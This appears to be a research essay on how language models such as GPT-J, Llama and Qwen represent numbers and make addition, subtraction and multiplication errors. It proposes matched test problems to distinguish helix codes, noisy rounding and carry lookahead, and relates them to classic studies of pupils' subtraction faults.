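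When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the rule, and generally fell less on other problems. The model still got most answers right, partly because other rules also contributed to them. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing the 25 neurons per layer that best matched each problem brought accuracy close to zero.

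In the example above, the model might write 168 or 178 if the neuron for the tens digit responds too weakly, or 157 if the neuron for the last digit responds too weakly. Wrong answers should therefore share some properties with the correct one, and they need not involve carries. Some failures could also be isolated, because a neuron that responds to most even numbers might not respond to 226.

This signature is only a derived prediction. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This helps explain why the model misses the correct answer, but not which wrong answer it gives.

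The account also can't fail a test unless its list of rules is fixed first, because almost any wrong answer has something in common with the correct answer, 158. For example, 157 has the same tens digit and 168 has the same last digit. The interventions could provide a stricter test, since silencing the neurons for last digits should produce wrong last digits, and silencing those for ranges should produce answers of the wrong size.

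### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a more regular code. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number a by a quantity that grows steadily with a, together with a position on each of four circles:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

T is the *period*, the amount by which a must grow to go once around the circle. The circle with period 10 works like a clock with ten hours. On 36 + 59, the model starts at 6 and moves on by 9, which brings it to 5, the last digit of 95. The circle with period 2 shows that the answer is odd, and the one with period 5 shows that it is a multiple of 5. The circle with period 100 puts the answer at 95, but 195 falls at the same point. To distinguish them, the model needs the quantity that grows steadily.

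To check that GPT-J uses this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark copied activity for the first number from one problem into another and measured how much this raised the score of the source problem's answer. At the most effective layer, copying the actual activity raised the score by 8.34, copying only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and copying a fitted polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

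They traced the answer's helix to feed-forward layers 14 to 18, with later layers turning it into an output. But they couldn't find the calculation that combines the two numbers. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Finding circles doesn't settle this, because small networks can add on circles by at least two methods, known as Clock and Pizza.

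We can derive an error signature from how far each circle would have to turn to produce a given mistake.

| Size of error | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 72° | 36° | 3.6° |
| 2 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 7.2° |
| 5 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 18° |
| 10 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 36° |

An error of 1 conflicts with every circle, and it moves the answer to the opposite side of the circle of period 2. An error of 10 conflicts only with the circle of period 100, and only by a tenth of a turn. Errors of 10 should therefore be more common than errors of 1.

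GPT-J's answers fit this prediction. It got 80.5% of the sums right. When it wrote a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the scores GPT-J gives to possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the correct answer also score highly. The scores also tend to decline as numbers get larger, which would explain why GPT-J more often answers too low.

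The evidence for the other models is less complete. In Llama3.1-8B, which got 98% of the sums right, the helix for the answer had less influence on the output. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses additional methods.

### Rough size and exact remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, removed parts of a model's code for numbers and measured the size of the resulting errors. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model, on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new problems right. They then separated its internal activity into slow components, which change gradually as numbers grow, and fast ones, which repeat every few numbers.

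For 15 + 93, the slow components raise the scores of all numbers near 108, and the fast ones raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder, such as even numbers or numbers ending in 8. The table shows the model's accuracy after the researchers removed each kind of component.

| Components removed | From feed-forward layers | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
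| Fast | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Removing the slow components from the feed-forward layers left the last digit correct but made the answers off by 10, 50 or 100. When the fast components were removed from attention, the errors were smaller than 6 and the last digit was often wrong. These errors are as expected if the slow components supply the answer's approximate size and the fast components supply its last digit.

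This confirms the signature for a deliberately damaged model, but errors in an intact model could have other causes. The intact model made only about 18 mistakes on some 6,800 test problems, too few to say much about the causes of such errors.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network on addition without first training it on text. It reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no strong fast components. Many of its errors were off by one, as we would expect from a model that estimates the size of the answer but has no separate check on the last digit.

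Anthropic found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path approximates the sum and another computes its last digit. For 36 + 59, the estimate must be less than 5 away from the correct answer, 95, or another number ending in 5 will be at least as close. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten gives 100, which is equally close to 95 and 105. Rounding only the second number gives 96, which is closest to 95. If the estimate were off by more than 5, the model should answer 85 or 105. This prediction is only our inference from Anthropic's description, which explains how the model gets the sum right.

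### What an error of ten can show

A model that answers 85 to 36 + 59 may have estimated the size of the sum poorly or lost a carry. The two explanations differ on when an answer can be too high or too low.

| Cause of the error | 36 + 59 = 95 (carry due) | 36 + 52 = 88 (no carry due) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong carry | 85 | 98 |
| Wrong size, correct last digit | 85 or 105 | 78 or 98 |

The useful answers here are 105 and 78, because a carry error can't produce either. A model can't drop a carry when there isn't one, and adding two numbers never produces a carry of 2.

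Kantamneni and Tegmark applied this kind of reasoning to GPT-J. If lost carries caused the answers that were 10 too low, the ones digits should sum to at least 10 in all of those problems, compared with 45% of random problems. But such sums were not significantly more common when GPT-J's answer was 10 too low than when it wasn't. Lost carries therefore can't be the main cause, although they could account for a few of the errors.

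Zhou and colleagues report that most errors in other models, all from 2023 or earlier, were multiples of 10: 93% for GPT-J, 73% for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If wrong answers were random, only about a tenth of errors would be multiples of 10. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the closed models also use periodic codes. But a wrong carry changes an answer by exactly 10 or 100, so mistakes in column addition would produce such errors too. It would be more informative to sort the errors by whether the answer was too high or too low and whether a carry was due.

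### Errors close in value and errors close as strings

These accounts also disagree about whether a model works with whole values or with separate digits. The numbers 199 and 200 differ by only 1 but have no digits in common, while 633 and 833 differ by 200 but share all but the first digit.

In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a very small transformer to add binary numbers from 0 to 127. They propose that it converts each number's digits into a single value for the whole number, adds these values as continuous quantities, and converts the result back into digits.

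One experiment tested whether the network works with values by leaving a block of 4,096 problems out of the training data in two ways. In one version, the missing problems looked similar as strings of digits, and the network still got all of them right. In the other, both numbers in each missing problem lay between 32 and 95, and the network got 93.7% of them right. This fits a network that works with values, because only the second version leaves a large gap in the range of training values.

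They also compared the network's internal activity across problems. In the third of the six layers that produce the answer, differences in activity matched differences in value more closely than they matched differences between the digit strings. In the other five layers, they matched the digit strings more closely, though only narrowly in the second and fourth. However, a tiny network trained only on binary sums may not resemble a language model.

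Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, reason that if a model adds values with some noise, most of its wrong answers should be close to the correct one. On 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, it should write 831 or 834 much more often than 633.

On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with answers below 1,000, most of Llama 3 8B's errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100 rather than small differences in value. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, showed a similar pattern on longer sums (15 numbers according to the paper's appendix, 20 according to its main text).

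This model writes a number below 1,000 as a single token, so the pattern can't come from writing the digits one at a time. The pattern is also evidence against simple noise in the whole value, but it doesn't show which process produces the errors. When seven numbers are added, the carry into the tens can be anything from 0 to 6. If that carry is off by one, the answer changes by 10. If the carry into the hundreds is off by one, the answer changes by 100. A poor estimate of the answer's size combined with a correct last digit could also produce these errors.

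Levy and Geva suggest that the model errs as if it had misread a digit in the problem. If so, the last digit should be wrong about as often as the tens digit, unless the model reads the last digit better. Another of their experiments suggests that it doesn't. When asked which of two numbers was larger, the model was wrong 6% of the time if they differed only in the ones digit, 3% if only in the tens and 8% if only in the hundreds. Since most of its addition errors leave the last digit correct, mistakes in carrying or estimating size seem more likely causes than misreading.

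The comparison results also count against the view that the model uses whole values. A model that compared noisy values should have done best on numbers that differ in the hundreds, since these are at least 100 apart, but the tested model did worst on them.

In Llama 3 8B, probes that read each digit from a separate circle recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time on average. Probes that read the whole number from one large circle almost always failed. In Mistral-7B, the digit probes reached 92%. *Modular Arithmetic* (August 2025) also suggests that models handle digits separately, since it found separate sets of neurons that affect different digits of the answer.

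Levy and Geva then tried to change one digit at a time. On 375 + 0, for example, they altered the activity for the tens digit to try to make the model answer 325. These changes produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and about half of the answers were close to it. Earlier methods that treat the number as a single value produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The model therefore uses the digit code to some extent, but it may store the number in other ways too.

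### A test around 100

Problems with answers just below and just above 100 separate these signatures well, because going from 99 to 100 changes every digit. For example, we can add 41, 42, 43, 44 and 45 to 57. The table shows the most likely errors if the model adds noise to a whole value, gets one carry wrong, or combines a poor estimate of size with the correct last digit.

| Problem | Correct answer | Noisy value | Wrong carry | Wrong size, correct last digit |
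|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 + 41 | 98 | 97 or 99 | 108 or 198 | 88 or 108 |
| 57 + 42 | 99 | 98 or 100 | 109 or 199 | 89 or 109 |
| 57 + 43 | 100 | 99 or 101 | 90 or 0 | 90 or 110 |
| 57 + 44 | 101 | 100 or 102 | 91 or 1 | 91 or 111 |
| 57 + 45 | 102 | 101 or 103 | 92 or 2 | 92 or 112 |

The most informative mistakes are answering 99 to 57 + 43 or 100 to 57 + 42. A model that adds noisy values should often be off by one like this, but a model that works digit by digit would have to get every digit wrong at once.

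If wrong carries cause the errors, the errors should also change direction at 100. Below 100, no carry is needed, so a wrong carry can only make the answer too high. From 100 onwards, the ones digits produce a carry that passes through the tens, and losing it can only make the answer too low. A model that estimates size poorly should make errors in both directions throughout the range.

The helix gives the same predictions as a poor estimate of size, since an error of 10 leaves three of its circles unchanged. GPT-J may need an extra control. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its internal code for numbers changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. Adding each number from 31 to 35 to the same 57 gives sums from 88 to 92, which cross 90 instead of 100. Crossing 90 requires a carry but not a third digit. If errors increase at 100 but not at 90,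 the cause is probably the new digit or the longer carry chain, rather than carrying in general.

Partial rules don't yet give a specific prediction for sums near 100. A neuron for answers from 90 to 100 would contribute to 57 + 43 but not to 57 + 44, while another might only start contributing at 100. The combined effect would depend on where the ranges of many neurons begin and end, so someone would have to list the neurons that respond near 100 before predicting it.

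Five problems are too few for a test. Of the 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark used, 493 have answers from 98 to 102. If errors were spread evenly, GPT-J would get about 96 of these wrong and Llama3.1-8B about 10. For GPT-J, sorting the existing answers would be a good start, although almost half of its wrong answers may not be numbers.

### Odd and even digits in multiplication

Periodic codes can also fail by preserving whether a digit is odd or even but losing its exact value. A model might then write 6 or 4 instead of 8, but rarely 7. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day looked for such errors by having five small models directly answer 16,991 multiplication problems, from 1 × 1 digit to 3 × 4 digits.

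When Qwen3.5-2B wrote a wrong tens digit, it had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
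| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma showed no such effect. They were also much less accurate, and Bolton and his colleagues suggest they may have been close to guessing on the larger products. But low accuracy doesn't always hide the effect. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity. The way a model splits numbers doesn't fully explain the difference either. Gemma reads one digit at a time, as the Qwen models do, and putting spaces between Llama's digits didn't produce the effect.

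Qwen3.5-2B's errors were different in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, where 64% and 85% of the wrong digits, respectively, were off by one, which suggests trouble with carries. But noisy rounding did badly on products of two two-digit numbers, where its squared errors were 2.7 times those from predicting the same error rate at every carry potential. Multiplication may not be a fair test of noisy rounding, because the carry potential can reach 17, compared with at most 3 when adding three numbers.

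The circle with period 2 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix represents whether the whole number is odd or even, which depends only on its last digit. The parity of the tens digit repeats every 20 numbers, and the helix has no circle with that period, so it does not easily explain the parity effect. A code with separate circles for each digit, closer to what Levy and Geva describe, would fit the effect better.

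Chance may also be too low a baseline for the weaker effects. Suppose a model calculates 34 × 26 but misreads 34 as 44. It gets 1144 instead of 884, and the wrong tens digit, 4, is even like the correct one, 8. The parity stays the same because the misread digit is multiplied by 6, so the error changes the product's tens digit by an even amount. If a model misread the tens digit of one two-digit number at random, about 66% of the resulting wrong tens digits would have the right parity. That is close to the figures for Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so those two models may produce their results without a parity code.

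Misreading is a less likely explanation for Qwen3.5-2B. Its parity figure is much higher, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Misreading a leading digit usually causes a much larger error. Testing the model on products of numbers with only odd digits could settle the question. For example, in 37 × 59 = 2183, misreading 37 as 47 gives 2773, which changes the tens digit from even to odd. On such problems, random misreading should preserve parity only about 39% of the time, while a parity code should preserve it nearly as often as before.

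## Carry tests and which carries go wrong

When a model writes 302 for 147 + 255, three features of the problem could explain the error. The carry from the units has to pass through the tens, and the model may handle carry chains poorly. The tens digits sum to 9, so they don't determine the carry into the hundreds on their own, and the model may be guessing. The carry potential is 1.02, so a slightly low estimate would lose the carry. These features usually occur together in random problems, so an experimenter has to choose problems where they occur separately.

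### Matched pairs

Four three-digit sums distinguish the effect of a neighbouring column that sums to 9 from the effect of being close to the carry boundary. The table gives the predicted error rates for the hundreds digit, using the noise level of 0.05 that Wen and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model.

| Problem | Answer | Tens sum | Ones sum | Carry potential | Noisy rounding | One-digit lookahead |
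|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 + 256 | 398 | 9 | 8 | 0.98 | 34% | 50% |
| 149 + 249 | 398 | 8 | 18 | 0.98 | 34% | 0% |
| 147 + 255 | 402 | 9 | 12 | 1.02 | 34% | 50% |
| 161 + 241 | 402 | 10 | 2 | 1.02 | 34% | 0% |

Like 247 + 158 and 252 + 153, the two problems with the same answer have the same carry potential but different tens sums. Noisy rounding therefore predicts equal error rates within each pair, but the lookahead rule predicts errors only when the tens digits sum to 9.

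The test needs both answers, 398 and 402, because a model may be biased toward carrying in ambiguous cases, as Gemma-2-9B seems to be. The lookahead rule would then predict more errors on 142 + 256 than on 147 + 255, though the error rate would still average 50%. A similar bias in a noisy estimate would also raise errors at 398 and lower them at 402, but by the same amount for both problems with the same answer.

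Fifty problems of each type would be enough to detect a difference in error rates for a model that makes a moderate number of errors. Suppose the model misses the hundreds digit on 12 of 50 problems like 142 + 256 and on none of 50 like 149 + 249. If the true error rates were equal, all 12 errors would fall on the problems like 142 + 256 in only about 1 in 9,000 tests.

Equal error rates would be evidence against the lookahead rule, but they wouldn't establish noisy rounding. All four problems contain a close carry next to the hundreds digit, so independent slips would also produce equal rates. Errors that depend only on the value of the answer would too.

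These predictions follow from the two rules, but neither of the studies that proposed the rules tested the predictions. Baeumel and colleagues sorted problems by the tens sum but not by carry potential, while Wen and colleagues plotted errors against carry potential without separating them by column sum.

The existing results give a hint about Mistral-7B, a 2023 model. Baeumel and colleagues' second test set includes problems like 149 + 249, and their fourth includes problems like 161 + 241. If the digits are otherwise random, the tens digits sum to 8 in about 20 of the 100 problems in the second set, and to 10 in about 20 of the 100 in the fourth. With noise of 0.05, which roughly fits Mistral-7B's overall accuracy when the tens digits sum to 9, the model should have missed the hundreds digit four or five times across the two sets. It made no errors, which would happen about one time in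 a hundred at that noise level.

That favours the column sum over closeness to the boundary as an explanation, at least for this model. Gemma-2-2B made five errors on the same two sets, but it also made two on problems with no carries, so errors unrelated to carrying could explain most of the five. Sorting the published answers by tens sum would show which sums the five errors occurred on.

In every problem with a ones sum of 18, such as 149 + 249, both numbers end in 9. A model could have a shortcut for such numbers, such as adding 150 and 250 and subtracting 2. The pair 143 + 252 and 146 + 249 avoids this. Both give 395 with a potential of 0.95, and the tens digits sum to 9 in the first and 8 in the second. However, the predicted error rate under noisy rounding is lower for this pair, about 16% instead of 34%, so the test needs more problems.

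The position of the digit also matters. In a three-digit answer the hundreds digit comes first, and Wen and colleagues found that errors on the first digit don't follow the same curve as errors in the middle of a number. The experimenter can avoid this problem by putting the same columns inside longer numbers. For example, 514231 + 325624 and 514931 + 324924 both give 839855. The digit to score is now the 3, which has a carry potential of 0.9855 in both problems.

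### Distance from the boundary

Comparing problems whose tens digits all sum to 9 also tests the accounts. The carry potential is 0.90 in 140 + 250 and 0.98 in 142 + 256. The lookahead rule predicts a 50% error rate on both, while noisy rounding, with noise of 0.05, predicts about 2% on the first and 34% on the second.

But 140 and 250 are round numbers, and a model may get their sum from 14 + 25 = 39, which could make it more accurate for reasons unrelated to carrying. The problem 141 + 251 = 392 avoids round numbers and keeps the tens sum at 9. Its potential is 0.92, for which noisy rounding predicts a 5% error rate.

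An answer close to a round number can cause a similar problem. When models get the first digit of 256 + 142 = 398 wrong, they tend to write 400. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to rounding after a carrying error, but a model might instead favor 400 from the start because it is close to 398. In that case it would make more errors at 398 than at 392, which noisy rounding also predicts.

Choosing different digits can't remove this confound, because a potential just below 1 always means that the answer's remaining digits are close to 99, which puts the answer just short of a rounder number. Problems just above the boundary can separate the two explanations. For 147 + 255 = 402, a pull towards 400 would help the model write the correct first digit, 4, whereas noise should make it write 3 about a third of the time.

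Combining this comparison with the matched pair for 398 gives a compact test of three accounts.

| Problem | Answer | Tens sum | Carry potential | Noisy rounding | One-digit lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141 + 251 | 392 | 9 | 0.92 | 5% | 50% |
| 142 + 256 | 398 | 9 | 0.98 | 34% | 50% |
| 146 + 246 | 392 | 8 | 0.92 | 5% | 0% |
| 149 + 249 | 398 | 8 | 0.98 | 34% | 0% |

If closeness to the boundary matters, errors should rise from 392 to 398 whether the tens digits sum to 8 or 9. If the sum of the tens digits matters, errors should rise when it changes from 8 to 9, for either answer. If slips are independent, the error rate should be the same on all four problems, since the tens column totals 9 in each once any carry is added. A model could also show both effects, for example if it usually looks only one column ahead and makes a noisy estimate when it looks further.

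The comparison works best when the noise is small. Wen and colleagues found a noise level of 0.25 for sums of five numbers. At that level, noisy rounding predicts error rates of 37% at 392 and 47% at 398. Telling those rates apart would take hundreds of problems, so it is better to start with sums of two numbers.

### Re-sorting close carries

Bie and colleagues have far more data on carrying errors than either of the other studies, but their close-carry class can't be used to distinguish between the accounts because it depends on column totals rather than column sums.

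A column's total is 9 when its digits sum to 9 with no incoming carry, or to 8 with one. The total is 10 when the digits sum to 10 with no incoming carry, or to 9 with one. The four problems in the matched pairs are one example of each case. The lookahead rule predicts errors only when the digits sum to 9, but the close-carry class includes all four cases without separating them.

Sorting close carry errors by column sum might help distinguish the lookahead rule from independent slips. If the lookahead rule is right, all of these errors should be next to a column sum of 9. If slips are independent, about 53% should be, because about 53% of close carries in long random numbers involve a column sum of 9.

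Under noisy rounding too, columns that sum to 9 and receive no carry are more likely to go wrong than columns that sum to 8 and receive one. The sum of two random numbers is usually near the middle of its range, which is where it starts to produce a carry. When a column sums to 9 and receives no carry, the digits to its right have often only just failed to produce one, so the potential is close to 1. When a column sums to 8 and receives a carry, those digits have often only just produced it, so the potential is closer to 0.9. The same reasoning applies in reverse above the boundary.

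| Account | Close carry errors next to a column sum of 9 |
|---|---|
| Independent slips | 53% |
| Noisy rounding, noise of 0.05 | 73% |
| Noisy rounding, noise of 0.0125 | 93% |
| One-digit lookahead | 100% |

With noise of 0.0125, a model would get about 5% of close carries wrong. So for a fairly accurate model, noisy rounding and the lookahead rule predict almost the same share, and a result of 95% would be weak evidence for either over the other.

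The errors need to be sorted by column sum and carry potential together. For each answer, the analyst would go through the digits from left to right, stopping after the first error, and record each digit's carry potential, the sum of the column to its right and whether the digit was correct. The correct digits are needed to calculate error rates. Within a narrow band of potentials, such as 0.94 to 0.96, noisy rounding predicts the same error rate whether the column to the right sums to 8 or 9, while the lookahead rule predicts errors only when it sums to 9.

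There should be plenty of data for this. Each model answered 10,000 problems averaging about 50 digits and containing roughly 96,000 close carries in total. Close carries after a model's first error in an answer are unusable, since the earlier mistake could have affected them. The analyst should also leave out answers in which the model misaligned the numbers.

Wen and colleagues' data would support a similar analysis, but in their sums of three numbers a carry can be as large as 2, and the lookahead rule has to guess when a column sum ends in 8 as well as 9. Potentials just above a whole number give the clearest comparison. For example, a potential of 1.02 can come from column sums of 10 and 2, 9 and 12, or 8 and 22. Noisy rounding predicts the same error rate for all three, while the lookahead rule predicts no errors for the first and a 50% error rate for the other two.

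### Does the length of the chain matter?

In early work on carries in long numbers, Jelassi and colleagues (2023) sorted their network's results by the total number of carries and by the longest run of consecutive carries. The network failed almost only on 20-digit sums with several carries.

True carry chains are much rarer than these runs. In random 20-digit sums, a carry passes through two or more columns that sum to 9 in about 8% of problems. The network failed on 43%, so these longer chains can't explain most of its failures. A carry passes through at least one such column in about 60% of problems, so difficulty with short chains could explain many of the failures.

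The position of the errors suggests a cause other than carry chains. Wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, and when just one was wrong, it was most often the first or second. Carry chains can end almost anywhere in a 20-digit number, so they should produce errors across the whole answer. The leading digits of a 20-digit sum, though, are the furthest from anything in the five-digit training examples.

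Jelassi and colleagues also trained networks to add each column without carrying, so that 99 and 35 gave 24. Networks that encode each digit's absolute position still failed on numbers longer than those in training, which shows that length alone can cause failures. Networks that encode the distances between digits, the kind used in the analysis of carries, did extend to longer numbers on this task. Carries may well have been part of the difficulty for those networks, but the experiment doesn't show whether the length of the carry chain mattered. These networks produce all the digits of an answer at once, so the results may not apply to language models that write from left to right.

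To test chain length alone, the experimenter can keep the numbers of digits and carries fixed and change only how many columns sum to 9. In each of the following problems, every column except the first produces a carry. Each problem therefore has five consecutive carries, so both of Jelassi and colleagues' measures would have the same value for all of them.

| Columns summing to 9 next to the first digit | Problem | Answer |
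|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346277 + 364835 | 711112 |
| 1 | 346277 + 354835 | 701112 |
| 2 | 346277 + 353835 | 700112 |
| 3 | 346277 + 353735 | 700012 |
| 4 | 346277 + 353725 | 700002 |

These problems can also measure how far ahead a model looks. We can extend the one-digit lookahead rule to a depth of k columns. Let R be the sum of the two k-digit numbers formed by the k columns to the right of the digit being written. The carry is then one of

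⌊R / 10<sup>k</sup>⌋ and ⌊(R + 1) / 10<sup>k</sup>⌋,

depending on whether another carry arrives from further right. The two values differ only when R is 10<sup>k</sup> − 1, which means that all k columns sum to 9. In that case the rule guesses. If no columns remain further right, nothing can arrive and the rule uses the first value.

A model with a lookahead of k should therefore make no errors on the first digit when fewer than k columns sum to 9, and be wrong half the time otherwise. The table shows the predicted error rates alongside those for noisy rounding.

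| Columns summing to 9 | Lookahead of 1 | Lookahead of 2 | Lookahead of 3 | Noisy rounding (noise of 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 49% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model that gets the first three rows right and then starts to fail must use a lookahead of at least three columns, and noise of 0.05 can't produce that pattern. But if errors appear as soon as one column sums to 9, the cause could be either a lookahead of one or noise, because each extra 9 also moves the potential closer to 1. The matched pairs can separate these two causes, and so can a change to the second row. In 346277 + 359835 = 706112, the thousands digits sum to 15 instead of 10, which raises the potential from 1.01 to 1.06. Noisy rounding would then give about 11% errors, while a lookahead of one would still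 give 50%.

The chain problems need two controls. Longer chains leave more zeros in the answer, so the set should include sums with the same answers but no carries, such as 300001 + 400001 = 700002. It should also include problems in which several columns sum to 9 but no carry reaches them. For example, changing 346277 + 353725 to 346277 + 353721 gives 699998, with four such columns and no carries. A model that always adds a carry to columns that sum to 9 would do well on the long chains but fail on this problem.

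### Attention heads for different chain lengths

A study presented at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, found that different attention heads handle carry chains of different lengths. It also found that an intervention raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%.

Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that attention is important for carrying. They trained probes on the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward part of each layer in Qwen3-4B. Information about the incoming carry increased in sharp steps in the attention outputs, and the feed-forward outputs mostly followed. But probes show only that the information is present, so they are weaker evidence than an intervention that changes the model's answers.

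If separate heads do handle longer chains, then Mistral-7B can look more than one column ahead, which would help explain why it does better than a coin flip when the tens digits sum to 9. But the rise to 38% isn't enough to show that the model resolves long chains after the intervention. On random sums of two 20-digit numbers, a model with a lookahead of one and no other weaknesses would also get about 38% right, though the match may well be a coincidence. Such a model might have to guess at any of 19 columns and would get past each one with a probability of 95%, for an accuracy of 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or about 0.38. With a lookahead of two, accuracy would be about 92%, and with three, about 99%.

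The original accuracy of 2% is too low for limited lookahead to be the only problem. If other errors were independent of the guesses, they would have to affect about 95% of problems to bring accuracy down from 38% to 2%. Misaligned digits are one possible cause, and an intervention that helped the model line up such long numbers could raise accuracy a lot without changing how it carries.

Comparing accuracy at each chain length before and after the intervention would show which of these happened. Better alignment should help on all the problems, including those with no carries, while better handling of long chains should help most on problems like 346277 + 353725. Disabling the heads one at a time would be a more specific test, because disabling a head that handles only carries through two columns should cause errors on chains of that length but not on shorter or longer ones.

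## Borrowing tests in subtraction

A borrow passes through columns whose digits are equal, much as a carry passes through columns whose digits sum to 9. In 823 − 427, the ones column needs a borrow because 3 is less than 7. Both tens digits are 2, so the tens column has to borrow from the hundreds, and the answer is 396. A model that used only the hundreds and tens columns to compute the first digit couldn't determine whether it should be 3 or 4. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs are equal, so borrow chains are about as rare in random problems as carry chains.

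The order of the numbers also matters in subtraction, since 823 − 427 is 396 but 427 − 823 is −396. A model that writes from left to right has to determine the sign before it writes any digit, and the sign can depend on the last column, as in 325 − 321 = 4 and 325 − 329 = −4.

Long before anyone tested neural networks this way, researchers were working out which faulty procedures would explain schoolchildren's subtraction errors.

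### Pupils who follow the wrong procedure

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, argue that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. One boy, whose teacher thought his mistakes were random, wrote down the carry and forgot the units digit whenever a column added up to 10 or more, so he answered 2975 + 1828 with 3191. Brown and colleagues suggest checking a diagnosis like this by predicting the pupil's answers to new problems.

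John Seely Brown and Richard Burton developed the method further in 1978. Brown and VanLehn then published a catalogue of subtraction faults in *Repair Theory* (1980). Each fault is a precise variation on the correct procedure, so it predicts the digits of every wrong answer. They accepted a fault only if it reproduced a pupil's answers to an entire test.

Suppose a pupil answers 52 − 37 with 25 instead of 15. The pupil may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 3 = 2. Or the pupil may have borrowed to get 12 − 7 = 5 but forgotten to reduce the 5 in the tens column. The two faults give the same answer here only because the units digits, 7 and 2, differ by 5. If the units digits differ by d, the first fault gives d in the units column and the second gives 10 − d. The problem 52 − 38 would therefore separate them, with answers of 26 and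 24.

A problem that borrows across a zero can separate many more faults. The table applies seven from the catalogue to 207 − 169.

| Procedure | 52 − 37 | 207 − 169 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 | 38 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 25 | 162 |
| Borrows without reducing the next column | 25 | 148 |
| Changes the 0 to 9 but doesn't borrow from the column beyond it | 15 | 138 |
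| Changes the 0 to 1 instead of borrowing across it | 15 | 58 |
| Borrows without reducing anything when the next digit is 0 | 15 | 48 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger, but only to avoid borrowing across a 0 | 15 | 42 |
| Writes 0 to avoid borrowing across a 0 | 15 | 40 |

The last five faults affect only problems that borrow across a zero, so a teacher who marked answers just as right or wrong couldn't tell them apart. But each fault gives a different answer to 207 − 169.

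Brown and VanLehn also tried to explain where the faults come from. They deleted one rule at a time from the correct procedure. If the incomplete procedure got stuck, they applied a simple repair, such as skipping the step or swapping the two digits. A computer then ran each resulting procedure on a screening test and compared its answers with those of the known faults. Three deletions and four repairs produced eleven procedures, eight of which they had already seen in pupils. Deleting rules is also a systematic way to list candidates for a network. However, the repairs are guesses about what children do when they get stuck, and a network may behave differently.

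### How many pupils the method could diagnose

Burton wrote a program called Debuggy that searched for faults automatically. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) reports that Debuggy analyzed the work of thousands of pupils and found 76 different faults. Some pupils had two faults at once. One of them answered 3005 − 28 with 1087, by skipping the zeros and borrowing from the 3 twice, and answered 34 − 14 with 24, by copying the digit when both digits in a column were equal.

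Many pupils' answers didn't fit any combination of known faults. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that diagnostic programs for subtraction failed on about half of the children they analyzed.

A pupil's errors can change from one problem to the next. VanLehn describes a third-grader who got four problems right and then met two that required borrowing across a zero. The child borrowed without reducing any other digit in the first, and subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in the second. VanLehn concludes that both errors arose because the child hadn't learned to borrow across zeros and improvised differently each time.

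A trained network's weights don't change between problems, so the network can't switch procedures from one day to the next. But it could use different procedures for different problems, and the best-fitting fault could fail to account for a large share of its errors.

### A borrow with three values

Quirke and colleagues found that their small transformers subtract by giving each column one of three borrow values, much like the carry values for addition. The value is yes if the top digit is smaller than the bottom digit, no if it is larger, and uncertain if the two are equal. As in addition, an uncertain column takes its value from the column to its right.

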